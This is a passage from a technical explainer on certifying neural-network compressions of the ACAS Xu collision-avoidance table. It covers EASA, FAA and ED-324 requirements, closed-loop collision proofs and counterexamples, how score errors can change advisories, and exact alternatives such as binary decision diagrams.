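The evidence for step 1 is the published standard, for step 2 the box-by-box proofs from DeepPoly, Reluplex and Planet, and for step 3 ordinary testing of the program that switches between the network and the stored entries. Step 4 follows from steps 2 and 3, but only for the cases those steps cover. The proofs covered one pair of speeds and one value of τ, and near a boundary between advisories they show only that the network gives one of the advisories found at the corners of the box.

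Damour and colleagues use a notation that includes a symbol called a defeater, which marks a circumstance in which a conclusion might be false. They attach one to the claim that the system is valid, noting that using standardised data may not be enough to demonstrate conformity.

In *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (2022), Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues developed the argument into patterns for a future industry standard on machine learning and applied them to ACAS Xu. Although several of the researchers belonged to the group drafting the standard, the team calls its work a free interpretation of the draft and warns that parts of it may have to change.

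### Verification and validation

In the draft standard, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, validation means making sure that the requirements for a learned component are correct, complete and suitable for their purpose. Verification means confirming that the datasets and the trained model meet those requirements. Machine-learning researchers, however, use "validation data" to mean examples that they hold back to tune a model during training.

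For the slower aircraft that follows the ownship at the same height, the table advises clear of conflict (COC). A tester who runs the network and gets COC has verified it for that state. An engineer who calculates that the gap grows by 200 ft every second, so no turn is needed, has validated the requirement. A system can pass one check and fail the other. The optimised policy for the simplified vertical system advised COC when a near mid-air collision (NMAC) was unavoidable. A perfect copy of that policy would have passed verification despite the flaw.

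Learned components often lack a complete requirement to validate. In a paper for a September conference of civil aviation directors, EASA (2026) notes that their behaviour may be difficult to describe fully by breaking system requirements down into smaller ones. The designers of ACAS Xu have already produced a full description of its behaviour and tested it in simulations and flight, and two standards bodies have published it. A manufacturer that installs the table can rely on that work, and Damour and colleagues want the same to be true for a manufacturer that installs a network.

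This works only if the network gives the rest of the system everything the table would have given it. ACAS Xu uses the cost of every advisory, not just the best one, because it averages the costs over the states the aircraft might be in. In the following invented example, two states are equally likely and the lowest cost is best.

| | Strong left | COC | Advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table, state A | 10 | 12 | strong left |
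| Table, state B | 30 | 20 | COC |
| Table, average | 20 | 16 | COC |
| Network, state A | 10 | 25 | strong left |
| Network, state B | 21 | 20 | COC |
| Network, average | 15.5 | 22.5 | strong left |

The network agrees with the table in both states, but the system turns left when it uses the network and flies straight when it uses the table. The box proofs can't detect this difference because they check only which cost is lowest. A manufacturer would need a further requirement on the costs themselves, or evidence that such differences are harmless.

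### Why add simulations to a proof?

Damour and colleagues considered whether the proof would be enough on its own. If the authorities accept the table, a network that correctly copies it might count as validated too. They concluded that an authority could still want more evidence, because nobody can trace a network's weights to requirements or follow how it reaches a decision. The authority might also doubt that the proved properties are correct and complete. They therefore developed simulation tests that compare the network-based and table-based systems in different encounter geometries.

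A proof can't reveal that someone proved the wrong property. The box rule, for example, lets a network delay a turn until the next distance on the grid, and simulations can show whether such delays matter over a whole encounter. Simulations with noisy sensors can also expose differences caused by averaging. But simulations only sample the possible encounters, so they can't replace the proof. Damour and colleagues also planned a reachability analysis, which bounds every path the aircraft could take, and to run the system on embedded hardware.

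The comparison is less informative for a system that rounds its inputs and matches the table at every grid state. With one intruder and perfect sensors, such a system would issue the same advisories as the table throughout every encounter. Simulations would then mainly test the averaging and the surrounding code.

### EASA's objectives

EASA's concept paper, currently at Issue 02, sets out what the agency expects from applicants who use machine learning. Christensen and colleagues list 11 objectives from the paper that running the network on every grid state would fully or partly meet. Objectives prefixed LM cover the learning process, and those prefixed IMP cover the implementation.

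| Objective | What EASA asks for | Answer from running every grid state |
|---|---|---|
| LM-04, LM-14 | a bound on generalisation, checked on test data | the test covers every state, so there is nothing to extrapolate |
| LM-09 | measured performance on test data | the figure is exact |
| LM-10, IMP-11 | requirements-based verification, before and after integration | every state is a test case with a known answer |
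| LM-12, IMP-09 | stable behaviour, including edge cases | every edge case on the grid is in the test |
| LM-13, IMP-10 | robustness in adverse conditions | same, with range checks for inputs beyond the grid |
| LM-16, IMP-12 | confirmation that verification is complete | the developer can count the states |

LM-04 calls for "quantifiable generalization bounds", which limit how much worse a model can do in operation than on the data used to assess it. EASA acknowledges that the bounds from statistical learning theory are often too loose for large networks. Random testing gives a tighter limit. If a developer tests a million randomly chosen states and finds no errors, the error rate is below about 3 in a million with 95% confidence. The standard tables have 449 million states, so about 1,350 of them could still be wrong, an uncertainty that testing every state removes.

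The VCAS networks have a generalisation gap of zero but are still wrong in 2.23% of grid states. The gap is zero because the developer has measured this error rate over the whole grid. The safety net then corrects the errors.

LM-10 calls for requirements-based verification of the trained model. Under both DO-178C and EASA's objectives, tests should cover all the requirements. If the table is the requirement, the exhaustive run covers all of it.

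IMP-11 applies to the inference model, the version that runs on the aircraft's computer. Christensen and colleagues say the same exhaustive run meets this objective, but they did the run on a workstation. Because rounding can differ between machines, a manufacturer would have to repeat the run on the aircraft's own computer and build the safety net from those results. For VCAS, checking all 36 million states takes about 28 minutes on a desktop processor, at 46 microseconds each. A processor 100 times slower would take about two days.

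### What does the mapping assume?

It assumes that the table is right, since Christensen and colleagues treat the table as the formal ground truth. It also assumes that the system rounds every input to the nearest grid state and that another part of the system handles inputs outside the grid. A faithful copy is only as stable as the table, so if a tiny change in a measurement flips the table's advisory, it flips the copy's too.

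EASA normally expects separate data for training and testing, and LM-09 and LM-14 both refer to a test data set. An applicant would therefore need EASA to accept the whole table in place of an independent test set.

The mapping was made for HCAS and VCAS, which cover only part of what the standard requires. HCAS, for instance, stops at 56,000 ft, while the standard requires surveillance out to about 85,000 ft for head-on encounters. Christensen and colleagues also assume that both aircraft broadcast their positions and that a pilot checks whether each advisory is safe before following it. An unmanned aircraft that turns automatically would not meet the assumption about the pilot. It might fall under EASA's Level 3 (advanced automation), which Issue 02 does not cover.

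Meeting these 11 objectives would not satisfy the whole concept paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe others on data quality, data recording and explainability (giving people understandable information about how a system reaches its results). Exhaustive agreement with the table does little for explainability, because it doesn't give a pilot a reason for the advisory.

### Where do the rules stand in late 2026?

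EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper in March 2024. It covers Level 1, in which a system assists people, and Level 2, in which people and the system work as a team. The paper is guidance, and until formal rules exist, EASA applies it to individual projects through special conditions.

Proposed Issue 03 followed on 3 June 2026. According to EASA (2026), it adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, and comments were due by 12 August. For the ACAS Xu argument, the most important change is that LM-04 becomes two objectives, one requiring a bound before training and the other a check afterwards. Christensen and colleagues say that the exhaustive run meets the second but that theoretical bounds are still too loose for the first. A developer could reply that the gap is known in advance to be zero because the training data already include every input the network will receive,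 but EASA would still have to accept that reasoning.

The binding rules are at an earlier stage. EASA proposed its first general requirements for AI in November 2025, and comments closed in March 2026. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency had not yet published its responses to the comments. A second proposal will apply the requirements to particular areas of aviation.

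The industry standard that Gabreau and colleagues anticipated is also unfinished. EUROCAE calls it ED-324, and its American partner, SAE International, calls it ARP6983. It is meant to do for machine learning what DO-178C does for ordinary software. The drafting committee's presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, August 2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's current project page, *WG-114*, lists the document as a draft, now due on 31 December 2026, with a companion report on use cases to follow in mid-2027.

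The first edition of the standard will cover only Levels C and D of the software scale, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, and the committee has not agreed on guidance for Levels A and B. If ACAS Xu is held to Level B, a neural version would fall outside both the standard and EASA's initial limit, however strong the evidence for it.

The safety net does not remove this limit, since EASA does not allow a lower assurance level for a learned component just because it is part of a larger system. The network would need the full rigour of its assigned level even with stored table entries covering its known errors.

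In the United States, the FAA has no detailed rules for machine learning. In its 2024 roadmap, the agency favours starting with low-risk uses and agreeing the evidence for each project in an "issue paper". Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA worries that ED-324 concentrates on how developers build a model rather than how the finished model behaves. The agency wants applicants to set requirements for properties such as expected error, sensitivity to small input changes and completeness of the data, then show that the deployed system meets them.

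The ACAS Xu argument seems well suited to that approach. A developer who has run the network on every grid state can give the exact error and show that the data are complete, regardless of the training process. Damour and colleagues put more weight on the process. One of the two aims of their case is to show that the developers worked with enough discipline to make errors unlikely.

### Has any authority accepted such an argument?

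No authority appears to have accepted such an argument for a real product. The nearest precedent is an FAA-approved issue paper for a small neural network from the avionics company Collins Aerospace. The network recommends a cruising altitude and replaces an algorithm that needed too much computing. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its training data and its operating conditions, and test results for accuracy and reliability. The issue paper records an agreed way to show that the network complies with the regulations, and applies to several equipment standards.

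That agreement shows that the FAA will consider a neural network in place of a conventional calculation. But the function is Level D, and the pilot is free to ignore its advice. A missing or incorrect collision-avoidance advisory is far more dangerous, and the agreement does not settle whether the FAA would accept an exhaustive match between a network and the table as evidence at Level B.

Bezzecchi and colleagues expected Europe's first formal approvals of learned components by the end of 2025. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois named alerting systems for runway overruns as the likely first application, followed by traffic detection, neither of which involves choosing an avoidance manoeuvre.

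## Does agreement with the table mean that the aircraft will not collide?

No, because a network that copies the table perfectly also copies any advice that leads to a collision. Checking agreement with the table tests single decisions (an open-loop check), but a collision results from a sequence of decisions and the motion of both aircraft (the closed loop).

When two aircraft approach each other head-on with plenty of time to turn, the ownship can avoid a collision by turning strong left or strong right, as long as it keeps turning the same way. If the system alternates between the two advisories every second, the heading swings three degrees one way and then back, and the ownship flies almost straight into the intruder. Each advisory still satisfies a property such as "the advisory is not clear of conflict (COC)". The table takes the previous advisory into account to discourage such reversals,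 but only an analysis of whole encounters can show whether that is enough.

### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran tried to prove that the 45 public networks never lead to a near mid-air collision (NMAC) at any speed, distance or angle in their training range. They assumed that the sensors are perfect, the ownship follows each advisory exactly and at once, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. These assumptions all favour the system, so although a real system must handle much harder conditions, it should at least be safe under these.

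Most pairs of aircraft that come within range of each other never get close, so Bak and Tran started from the collisions and worked backwards. They divided all possible NMACs into sets of similar states, using:

- 4 squares, 500 ft wide, for the relative position
- 11 ranges of ownship speed and 12 of intruder speed, each 100 ft/s wide
- 240 ranges of heading, each 1.5 degrees wide
- 5 previous advisories
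- 2 vertical cases, in which the aircraft either stay at the same height or lose their vertical separation at the moment of the collision

These multiply to 1,267,200 partitions. For each one, the program works out where the aircraft must have been a second earlier, given the last advisory. It rounds those earlier states to a grid, runs the networks on them, and keeps only the states in which a network would have given that advisory. Then it goes back another second. The search ends when no states are left, or when the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart, where the system is not yet active.

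If the search runs out of states in every partition, a system that rounds its inputs this way cannot collide. If the search gets beyond 60,760 ft, it has found a complete path from a normal start to a collision. Bak and Tran then replay the encounter with exact measurements. If the original networks avoid the collision, Bak and Tran make the rounding finer and search again. They prove that this process ends either with a proof for the rounded system or with a collision in the original system.

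The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and aircraft using the original networks also collided. Bak and Tran describe four encounters in detail.

| Case | Ownship speed | Intruder speed | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | the system turns the ownship as soon as the intruder is in range, but they still collide |
| B | 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | the system turns the ownship into the path of an intruder coming from behind |
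| C | 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | the system keeps advising a right turn until the aircraft collide |
| D | 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | after more than two minutes, the advisory flips from weak left to strong right |

These cases vary in seriousness. In case C, the aircraft are 498.5 ft apart when they lose vertical separation, 1.5 ft short of the 500 ft limit. The intruders in cases A, B and C also fly faster than the roughly 1,013 ft/s that the published standard allows, while the intruder in case D stays within that limit.

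In case A, the system already alerts early enough to avoid a collision, although Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix the case by making it alert earlier. At the first alert, the ownship is about 6,200 ft from the intruder's straight path. At 140 ft/s, a strong turn follows a circle with a radius of about 2,700 ft and a weak turn one of about 5,400 ft. Holding a strong left, a strong right or a weak left would have kept the ownship at least 2,500 ft from the intruder's path. The system chose a weak right, the only turn that leads to that path.

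### The tail chase

Case B is the most worrying of the four because the aircraft would have been safe without the system. Both aircraft are at the same height, and the intruder starts 61,462 ft away, behind the ownship and slightly to its left. The intruder flies almost ten times as fast as the ownship, on a heading 17 degrees to the right of the ownship's. If both aircraft flew straight on, the intruder would cross behind the ownship and pass about 4,300 ft to its right after 62 seconds.

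The system first gives COC for seven seconds. With the intruder still 54,540 ft away, it advises a weak right, which takes the ownship towards the intruder's path. It keeps the ownship turning right for the rest of the encounter, mostly weakly but sometimes strongly. After 61 seconds, the ownship has turned 88 degrees and is 254 ft from the intruder.

The penalty for ending an alert while the aircraft are still due to pass within 4,000 ft of each other may have contributed. In case B, the projected distance falls below 4,000 ft after about two seconds of turning. If the networks learned the penalty, turning itself made the system less likely to end the turn.

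### What the search could prove

Most of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried again with the ownship's speed limited to 1,000–1,200 ft/s and finer rounding, which gave 3.7 million partitions. In 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors, they proved that the rounded system never collides in this range, whatever the intruder's speed. When the ownship's speed was between 950 and 1,000 ft/s, the proof failed and the search found case C.

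The proof covers only a system that rounds its inputs, so aircraft using the original networks could still collide at these speeds. The speed range is also of little practical use, since 1,000 ft/s is about 590 knots, faster than airliners normally cruise. But the result shows that the method can prove safety as well as find faults.

Random simulation was much less effective at finding the extreme cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters under the same ideal assumptions. When the aircraft stayed at the same height, each batch contained about 17 collisions, or one in 88,000 encounters. When they were closing vertically, there were about seven collisions in all 150 million encounters.

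| | Random simulation | Backward search |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest intruder in a collision, same height | 928 ft/s | 390 ft/s |
| Fastest ownship in a collision, same height | 452 ft/s | 882 ft/s |
| Fastest ownship in a collision, closing vertically | 343 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

A developer who had only the simulations might conclude that intruders below 900 ft/s are safe, and would miss case D.

Collisions are more likely when the intruder turns. In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) simulated a million random encounters for each of several intruder behaviours. About 0.0008% ended in a collision when the intruder flew straight, compared with 0.04–0.06% when it turned steadily. Sheikhi and Bak believed that no tool available at the time could verify even the full straight-flying case without rounding.

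### Proofs for HCAS and VCAS

Julian and Kochenderfer had better results with the simplified systems HCAS and VCAS. They divided the state space into small cells and used the verifier ReluVal to list every advisory the networks could give in each cell. Then they started with all the states in which an encounter can begin and worked forward, second by second, to calculate which cells the aircraft could reach.

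For HCAS this took 74.1 million cells, 14.8 billion queries and 227 hours of processor time. The set of reachable cells eventually stopped changing and contained no NMAC, which proves that the aircraft never collide, however long the encounter lasts. They always stay at least 1,046 ft apart.

This proof assumes that the ownship flies at 200 ft/s and the intruder at 185 ft/s, that the intruder does not turn, and that the ownship turns at exactly the expected rates. Julian and Kochenderfer then relaxed these assumptions for both systems.

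| System | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HCAS | both aircraft's turn rates vary slightly | not proved |
| HCAS | turn rates vary by up to 0.2 degrees per second, with networks retrained to alert more | proved |
| HCAS | the intruder is as fast as the ownship | not proved |
| HCAS | position errors of up to 5% | not proved |
| VCAS | vertical acceleration varies by up to 5 ft/s² | proved |
| VCAS | vertical acceleration varies by up to 6 ft/s² | not proved |
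| VCAS | the pilot reacts up to three seconds late | not proved |
| VCAS | same delay, with added code that prevents a second reversal | proved |

The method can return "not proved" for a system that never collides, because it assumes that any advisory possible somewhere in a cell is possible everywhere in it, and so considers some paths that could never happen. Bak and Tran check each collision they find by replaying it on the original networks, so the collisions they report can happen with those networks. When they fixed the speeds at 200 and 185 ft/s, their method proved the rounded version of the larger ACAS Xu networks safe in 61 seconds.

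Several of the failures involve the alternating turns described at the start. With 5% position errors, many cells allow both a strong left turn and a strong right turn, so the analysis cannot rule out endless reversals. With a delayed pilot, VCAS might advise a descent while the pilot is still following an earlier instruction to climb. The ownship then passes above the intruder, the system switches to a climb, and the pilot starts to descend, even though each advisory is reasonable for the state in which the system gives it.

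### Would the table have collided too?

The title of Bak and Tran's paper, *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, implies that compression caused the collisions. They did not run the table on the same encounters, so the collisions may come from errors in the networks or from the table itself. Anyone with the prototype table could find out by replaying the four cases, but outside researchers do not have it.

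Case D looks most like a network error. The advisory flips from weak left to strong right when the intruder crosses the line directly behind the ownship, where its angle jumps from −π to π. Both values mean the same direction, so a correctly optimised table should give them the same scores. But they are at opposite ends of the network's input range, so the network can give them different scores. The other three cases show no similar sign of a network error.

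Formal studies of the vertical tables for airliners show that a table can have such faults. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) examined a development version called Run 13. For each advisory, they derived a formula for the intruder positions where following it avoids an NMAC. They proved the formulas correct with a theorem prover, then compared them with the table's advisory at all 648.6 billion grid points.

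At 97.7% of the points, the table's advisory was safe or no other advisory would have been safe either. At the other 2.3%, or about 15 billion points, the table's advisory could lead to an NMAC that a different advisory would prevent. In one example, the ownship is climbing at 3,000 ft/min towards an intruder that is 1,200 ft higher and descending at the same rate. Without an advisory, they would pass about 1,000 ft apart vertically. The table tells the pilot not to climb, so the ownship levels off and comes within 67 ft of the intruder. The main cause was an inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet, and the designers then set out to improve that estimate.

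The 2.3% is not a collision rate. Jeannin and colleagues assume that the pilot follows one advisory forever, whereas the real system can strengthen or reverse it a second later. They also leave out the online costs.

Their formulas can also extend checks of single decisions to whole encounters. If every advisory a system gives is safe to follow indefinitely, the system never causes a collision under the model's assumptions. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) applies this idea to vertical collision-avoidance networks and obtains a guarantee that covers unlimited time. Agreement with the table gives no such guarantee, because the table does not always satisfy the formulas.

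Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues tested the next version, Run 14, in *Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks*. They simulated encounters that passed through states chosen because the system's advice there could lead to a collision although better advice was available. About 90% of these encounters ended in an NMAC. The researchers then added a controller that steps in at the last moment when a safe advisory still exists. It prevented every NMAC when sensor noise stayed within the limits assumed in the proofs, and cut the rate to about 45% when noise exceeded those limits.

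In 500,000 more typical encounters, the same controller lowered the probability of an NMAC only from 1.69 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.63 × 10⁻⁴, because the dangerous states are very rare in ordinary traffic.

These results concern vertical advisories for airliners, so they do not show that aircraft following the ACAS Xu table would have collided in Bak and Tran's cases. But they do make it unsafe to assume that the aircraft would have stayed clear of each other.

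### Why is the table not collision-free?

*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains that the optimiser balances the risk of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) against a penalty for alerting, so the designers did not ask for a table that rules out collisions.

In the invented example from the first section, the system gave no alert when flying straight carried a 0.3% risk of an NMAC. About three in every thousand such encounters would end in an NMAC, even if the table contains no error and a turn would have prevented all of them.

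A higher penalty for collisions would prevent some of them but also cause more alerts, and pilots may ignore or switch off a system that alerts too often. Kochenderfer and colleagues expect TCAS, the present airliner system, to alert too often to be useful once aircraft fly closer together.

A worst-case proof fails if an NMAC is possible, however unlikely. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore had to assume more predictable aircraft in the proof than in the model they used to optimise the HCAS table. That model allowed the intruder to turn at up to 1 degree per second and the ownship at up to 1.5 degrees per second under COC, but their basic proof allows neither turn.

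No system can prevent every collision. A faster intruder that chases the ownship can always catch it, and two aircraft may already be too close to avoid each other when the system first detects the threat. A more realistic requirement is that the system never give advice that allows a collision when other advice would prevent it. The table does not guarantee this either, because it allows small risks to reduce the number of alerts.

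Average risk is still a sensible way to decide whether aircraft are safer with the system than without it. But Bak and Tran point out that the average can improve even if the system causes some collisions, as in the tail chase. The authorities could reasonably accept this if the system prevents many more collisions than it causes, but the designers would still want to find and fix such cases.

### How can two systems with the same advisories behave differently?

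A network that gives the same advisory as the table in every state can still make the aircraft fly differently. An earlier example showed this for one encounter with two possible states, whose scores the system averages. It can also happen when the system adds up the scores for several intruders.

In this invented example, one intruder is ahead to the left and another is ahead to the right. The highest score is best, and both strong turns score much lower than the advisories shown.

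| | Weak left | COC | Weak right | Advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table, left intruder | −20 | −8 | −5 | weak right |
| Table, right intruder | −5 | −8 | −19 | weak left |
| Table, total | −25 | −16 | −24 | COC |
| Network, left intruder | −20 | −13 | −5 | weak right |
| Network, right intruder | −5 | −13 | −19 | weak left |
| Network, total | −25 | −26 | −24 | weak right |

The network gives the same advisory as the table for each intruder, and its only errors are two COC scores that are 5 points too low. But the ownship turns towards the intruder on the right with the network, instead of flying straight on between the intruders as it does with the table.

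The asymmetric loss makes such errors more likely because it only lightly penalises underestimating the scores of second-best advisories, which are often the best compromise between two intruders.

ACAS Xu can also rate each advisory by its worst score for any single intruder. In the example, the table and the network would then both choose COC, with worst scores of −8 and −13. If the network had scored COC at −21 for each intruder, it would still have matched the table's advisory for each one separately, but it would have chosen a weak right for the pair.

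A limit on the score errors would close this gap. Suppose no network score differs from the table's by more than ε. Averaging the scores over possible positions keeps every error within ε, so the network chooses the same advisory as the table whenever the table's best advisory outscores the next best by more than 2ε. Adding scores for n intruders can multiply the error by n, so the difference must then exceed 2nε.

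The large network of Julian and colleagues had a root mean square error of 0.923 points. Even if no error exceeded that, the guarantee would require a lead of 3.7 points with two intruders and 55 points with 30, the most the system has to handle. In practice, many errors would cancel out. In one simulation by Julian and colleagues, ten aircraft that all followed the networks stayed at least 5,564 ft apart, but one example cannot rule out a bad combination.

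For a system that rounds its inputs, a developer can find ε with little extra computation, because running the network on every grid state also gives every score. The developer could then store the table's scores wherever the error exceeds a chosen limit, not just where the advisory is wrong. This would make the safety net larger, and a lower limit would enlarge it more.

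## If the table exists, is a neural network needed?

A developer can check the networks against the complete table, but the table could also replace them, since it already contains an answer for every grid state. Using both makes sense only if the table is too large to store on the aircraft. The table can then stay on the ground as a reference while the aircraft carries the much smaller network. The case for a network therefore depends on whether a simpler, exact copy of the table would fit on the aircraft. A copy of the advisories would fit easily, but ACAS Xu also needs the scores, which take up far more space.

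### How much space do the advisories take up?

The prototype table stores five four-byte scores, or 160 bits, for each of its 120 million states, for a total of 2.4 GB. Three bits are enough to encode one of the five horizontal advisories, so a list with only the advisory for each state would take up 45 MB. That is well under the 120 MB that Julian and colleagues considered small enough for older avionics. To use the list, a program would round the encounter to the grid, calculate the entry's position and read the advisory.

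The same calculation works for HCAS and VCAS, the simplified systems that Christensen and colleagues compressed. Their networks and safety nets also return only an advisory, so a list of advisories is a fair comparison. HCAS has 40 grids of 53,792 states, and VCAS has 9 grids of 4,053,465 states. VCAS has nine possible advisories, so each entry in its list needs four bits.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
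| Grid states | 2,151,680 | 36,481,185 |
| Networks with safety net, as published | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| List with one byte per advisory | 2.1 MiB | 34.8 MiB |
| List with three or four bits per advisory | 0.8 MiB | 17.4 MiB |

For HCAS, the networks are larger than the list even without the safety net. Each network's 21,105 parameters take up 84 kB, while the 53,792 advisories it replaces take up 54 kB at one byte each.

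For VCAS, whether the network and its safety net take less space than the packed list depends on how the software stores the safety net. Even the compact format described earlier, at about 20 MiB, is slightly larger than the packed list. Christensen and colleagues also mention storing grid positions instead of coordinates. A position within a VCAS grid needs 22 bits and the advisory 4, so the 814,000 stored states would take about 2.5 MiB and the whole system about 4 MiB, less than a quarter of the size of the packed list. A network with a safety net can therefore be smaller than a plain list if the grid is large and the network makes few mistakes.

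Christensen and colleagues instead compare their systems with a table of at least 4 GiB, which makes HCAS smaller by a factor of about 860 and VCAS by about 18. But that table contains scores, which the compressed systems omit, and it covers the full range of speeds, while HCAS covers only one pair. With four-byte scores, HCAS's own table would take up 41 MiB and VCAS's about 1.2 GiB. The compressed systems are smaller than these tables by factors of about 9 and 6, and dropping the scores would by itself shrink the tables by more than that.

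### Binary decision diagrams

The standard tables have 449 million states, so storing their advisories would take 168 MB even at three bits each. Boniol and colleagues stored the advisories exactly, in much less space, as binary decision diagrams (BDDs). A BDD is a flowchart of yes-or-no tests in which identical parts appear only once.

They illustrate the idea with a function of three variables that is true if x and y are both true, or if y and z are both true. For example, x could mean "the intruder is ahead", y "the intruder is close" and z "the intruder is fast". If the system turns when the function is true, it turns for any close intruder that is ahead, fast or both.

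A full decision tree that tests x, then y, then z has one test of x, two of y and four of z, or seven in total. Removing any test whose answer makes no difference and merging identical parts makes the tree smaller. The result depends on the order of the tests.

- **x, y, z:** If the intruder is ahead, only y matters. If it isn't ahead, both y and z matter. This takes four tests, because y appears in both branches.
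- **y, x, z:** If the intruder isn't close, the answer is no. If it is close and ahead, the answer is yes. Otherwise z decides. This takes three tests.

For a given order, each function has exactly one fully reduced diagram. Two versions of a table therefore agree if and only if their fully reduced diagrams in that order are identical, which is easy to check.

To apply this to ACAS Xu, Boniol and colleagues number the grid values of each variable and write the numbers in Gray code, a form of binary in which neighbouring numbers differ by only one bit. For example, 3 and 4 are 010 and 110 in Gray code, but 011 and 100 in ordinary binary. Neighbouring states usually have the same advisory, so Gray code helps the diagram to merge them. Time to loss of vertical separation and the two speeds need four bits each, and distance and the two angles need six each, so a state becomes 30 yes-or-no variables.

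Each advisory has its own diagram, which is true for exactly the states where the table gives that advisory. Boniol and colleagues confirmed that every state belongs to exactly one of the five diagrams, so they could leave out the largest. A state that belongs to none of the other four must belong to it. Automatically reordering the tests also saved space. For the table used after a strong right, it cut the number of tests from 902,180 to 483,638.

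| Form of one standard table | Size | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| Original table | 944 MB | exact |
| List with three bits per advisory | 34 MB | none |
| Nine networks | 0.5 MB | approximate |
| Nine networks with safety net | at least 65 MB | approximate |
| Decision diagram | 1.8–2.8 MB | none |

The five diagrams take up 11.9 MB in total. Boniol and colleagues ran the finished code on every table entry and found no differences. Each diagram is 340 to 520 times smaller than its table, mostly because it leaves out the costs. The diagrams are 12 to 19 times smaller than the packed list.

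The 65 MB figure for the networks with a safety net comes from an earlier doctoral thesis. It applies with one of the table's variables held fixed, so covering a whole table would probably take more, and 65 MB is already about twice the size of the packed list.

A list or diagram would also be easier to certify. Neither is a learned component, so EASA's machine-learning objectives and its initial limit on the assurance level of learned components would not apply. The generated code for the diagrams is about 1.5 million lines long, but nearly all of it encodes their structure, and only a few hundred lines evaluate them.

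### Are the diagrams fast enough?

Boniol and colleagues timed the networks and the largest diagram on 10 million random states, using a desktop computer and four small embedded boards. They then ran only the diagram on an FPGA, a chip with configurable circuits. The times below are in microseconds.

| Hardware | Network, average | Network, longest | Diagram, average | Diagram, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
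| Desktop (Intel Core i7) | 1.6 | 3,010 | 0.45 | 2,640 |
| BeagleBone Green | 514 | 16,358 | 7.4 | 5,786 |
| BeagleBone X15 | 72 | 5,267 | 2.9 | 1,064 |
| RISC-V board | 279 | 4,574 | 5.4 | 404 |
| Kria KR260 | 199 | 1,400 | 3.1 | 188 |
| ZCU102 (FPGA) | | | 1.4 | 2.2 |

On the embedded boards, the diagram was on average 25 to 70 times faster than a network. It needs about 30 tests for each advisory tried, while a network needs 13,000 multiplications. Running times were by far the steadiest on the FPGA, although the diagram used over 70% of its on-chip memory.

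Some of these measurements look unreliable. The shortest network time on the desktop was 0.009 microseconds, too short for 13,000 multiplications, so some of the timed calls may not have run a network. The original table took 123 microseconds on average on the same computer, far longer than the networks. Julian and colleagues, however, had found that their small networks and the table took almost the same time. A single read from main memory takes roughly 0.1 microseconds, so the program may have been fetching table entries from disk.

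Speed is unlikely to decide the choice between the table and a network, because the system needs at most hundreds of evaluations per second and even the slowest board could run a network about 1,900 times per second.

### The scores

Without the scores, a list or diagram of advisories can't handle sensor uncertainty, several intruders or online costs. Boniol and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams handle only single-intruder encounters.

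If one advisory is the best for every possible position and every intruder, it also has the best total, so without online costs the system could use that advisory and ignore the scores. This probably covers much of an ordinary flight, when all traffic is far away and every lookup returns clear of conflict (COC). The scores matter when the lookups give different best advisories, such as a left turn for one intruder and a right turn for another. A poor compromise in those encounters could be dangerous.

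Storing the exact costs takes a lot of space. The five standard tables take up 4.7 GB, even though each cost seems to occupy only two bytes. Boniol and colleagues estimate that adding the lowest cost to a diagram would take about 15 more bits and make it much larger. Adding up costs over positions or intruders would require the costs of all five advisories, not just the lowest. The diagrams are small because large regions share one advisory, but costs change from one grid state to the next, so a diagram that included them would have far fewer identical parts. Boniol and colleagues suggest handling regions with a constant advisory separately to make room for the costs, but they have not tried this.

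Engineers had already compressed score tables without neural networks. In *Compression of Optimal Value Functions for Markov Decision Processes*, Kochenderfer and Monath (2013) rounded each score to two bytes, sorted the scores within each state and stored identical sets only once. LZMA, a general-purpose compression method, produced smaller files but couldn't retrieve single entries in real time. According to Julian and colleagues, Kochenderfer and Monath's method worked well enough for the vertical tables of the airliner version, but the ACAS Xu tables were much larger.

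Their own method splits the ACAS Xu table into 25 parts, one for each pair of previous and next advisories. It subtracts from each part its lowest scores over τ, then stores a single copy of parts that have become nearly identical. Neither this method nor decision trees could store the scores as accurately as the large network in a similar amount of space.

This is a good reason to use a network, but the scores, which only the network provides, remain unverified. The box proofs in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* and the grid checks by Christensen and colleagues guarantee only the advisories, which the simpler diagrams reproduce exactly in 12 MB.

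The limit on score errors described in the previous section would close this gap. A manufacturer could also combine the two methods, using the diagrams when all the lookups agree and the network's scores when they don't. The simple cases would then match the table exactly, and the manufacturer could focus its network testing on the rest. Nobody appears to have tested such a design.

### Smoother decisions

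A network can also use exact measurements instead of rounding them to the grid, which sometimes helped in simulations. But this advantage is hard to combine with a guarantee that the network agrees with the table. If the reference is the table with nearest-neighbour lookup, a smoother boundary between two advisories counts as disagreement. The grid check removes the smoothing, and the box proofs allow only a little of it.

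A program can also make smooth decisions without a network by interpolating between the table's scores around the exact state. With five continuous variables, this means combining 32 entries. The scores must still fit in the aircraft's memory, so smoothness adds little to the case for a network beyond the need to save storage.

### Larger tables

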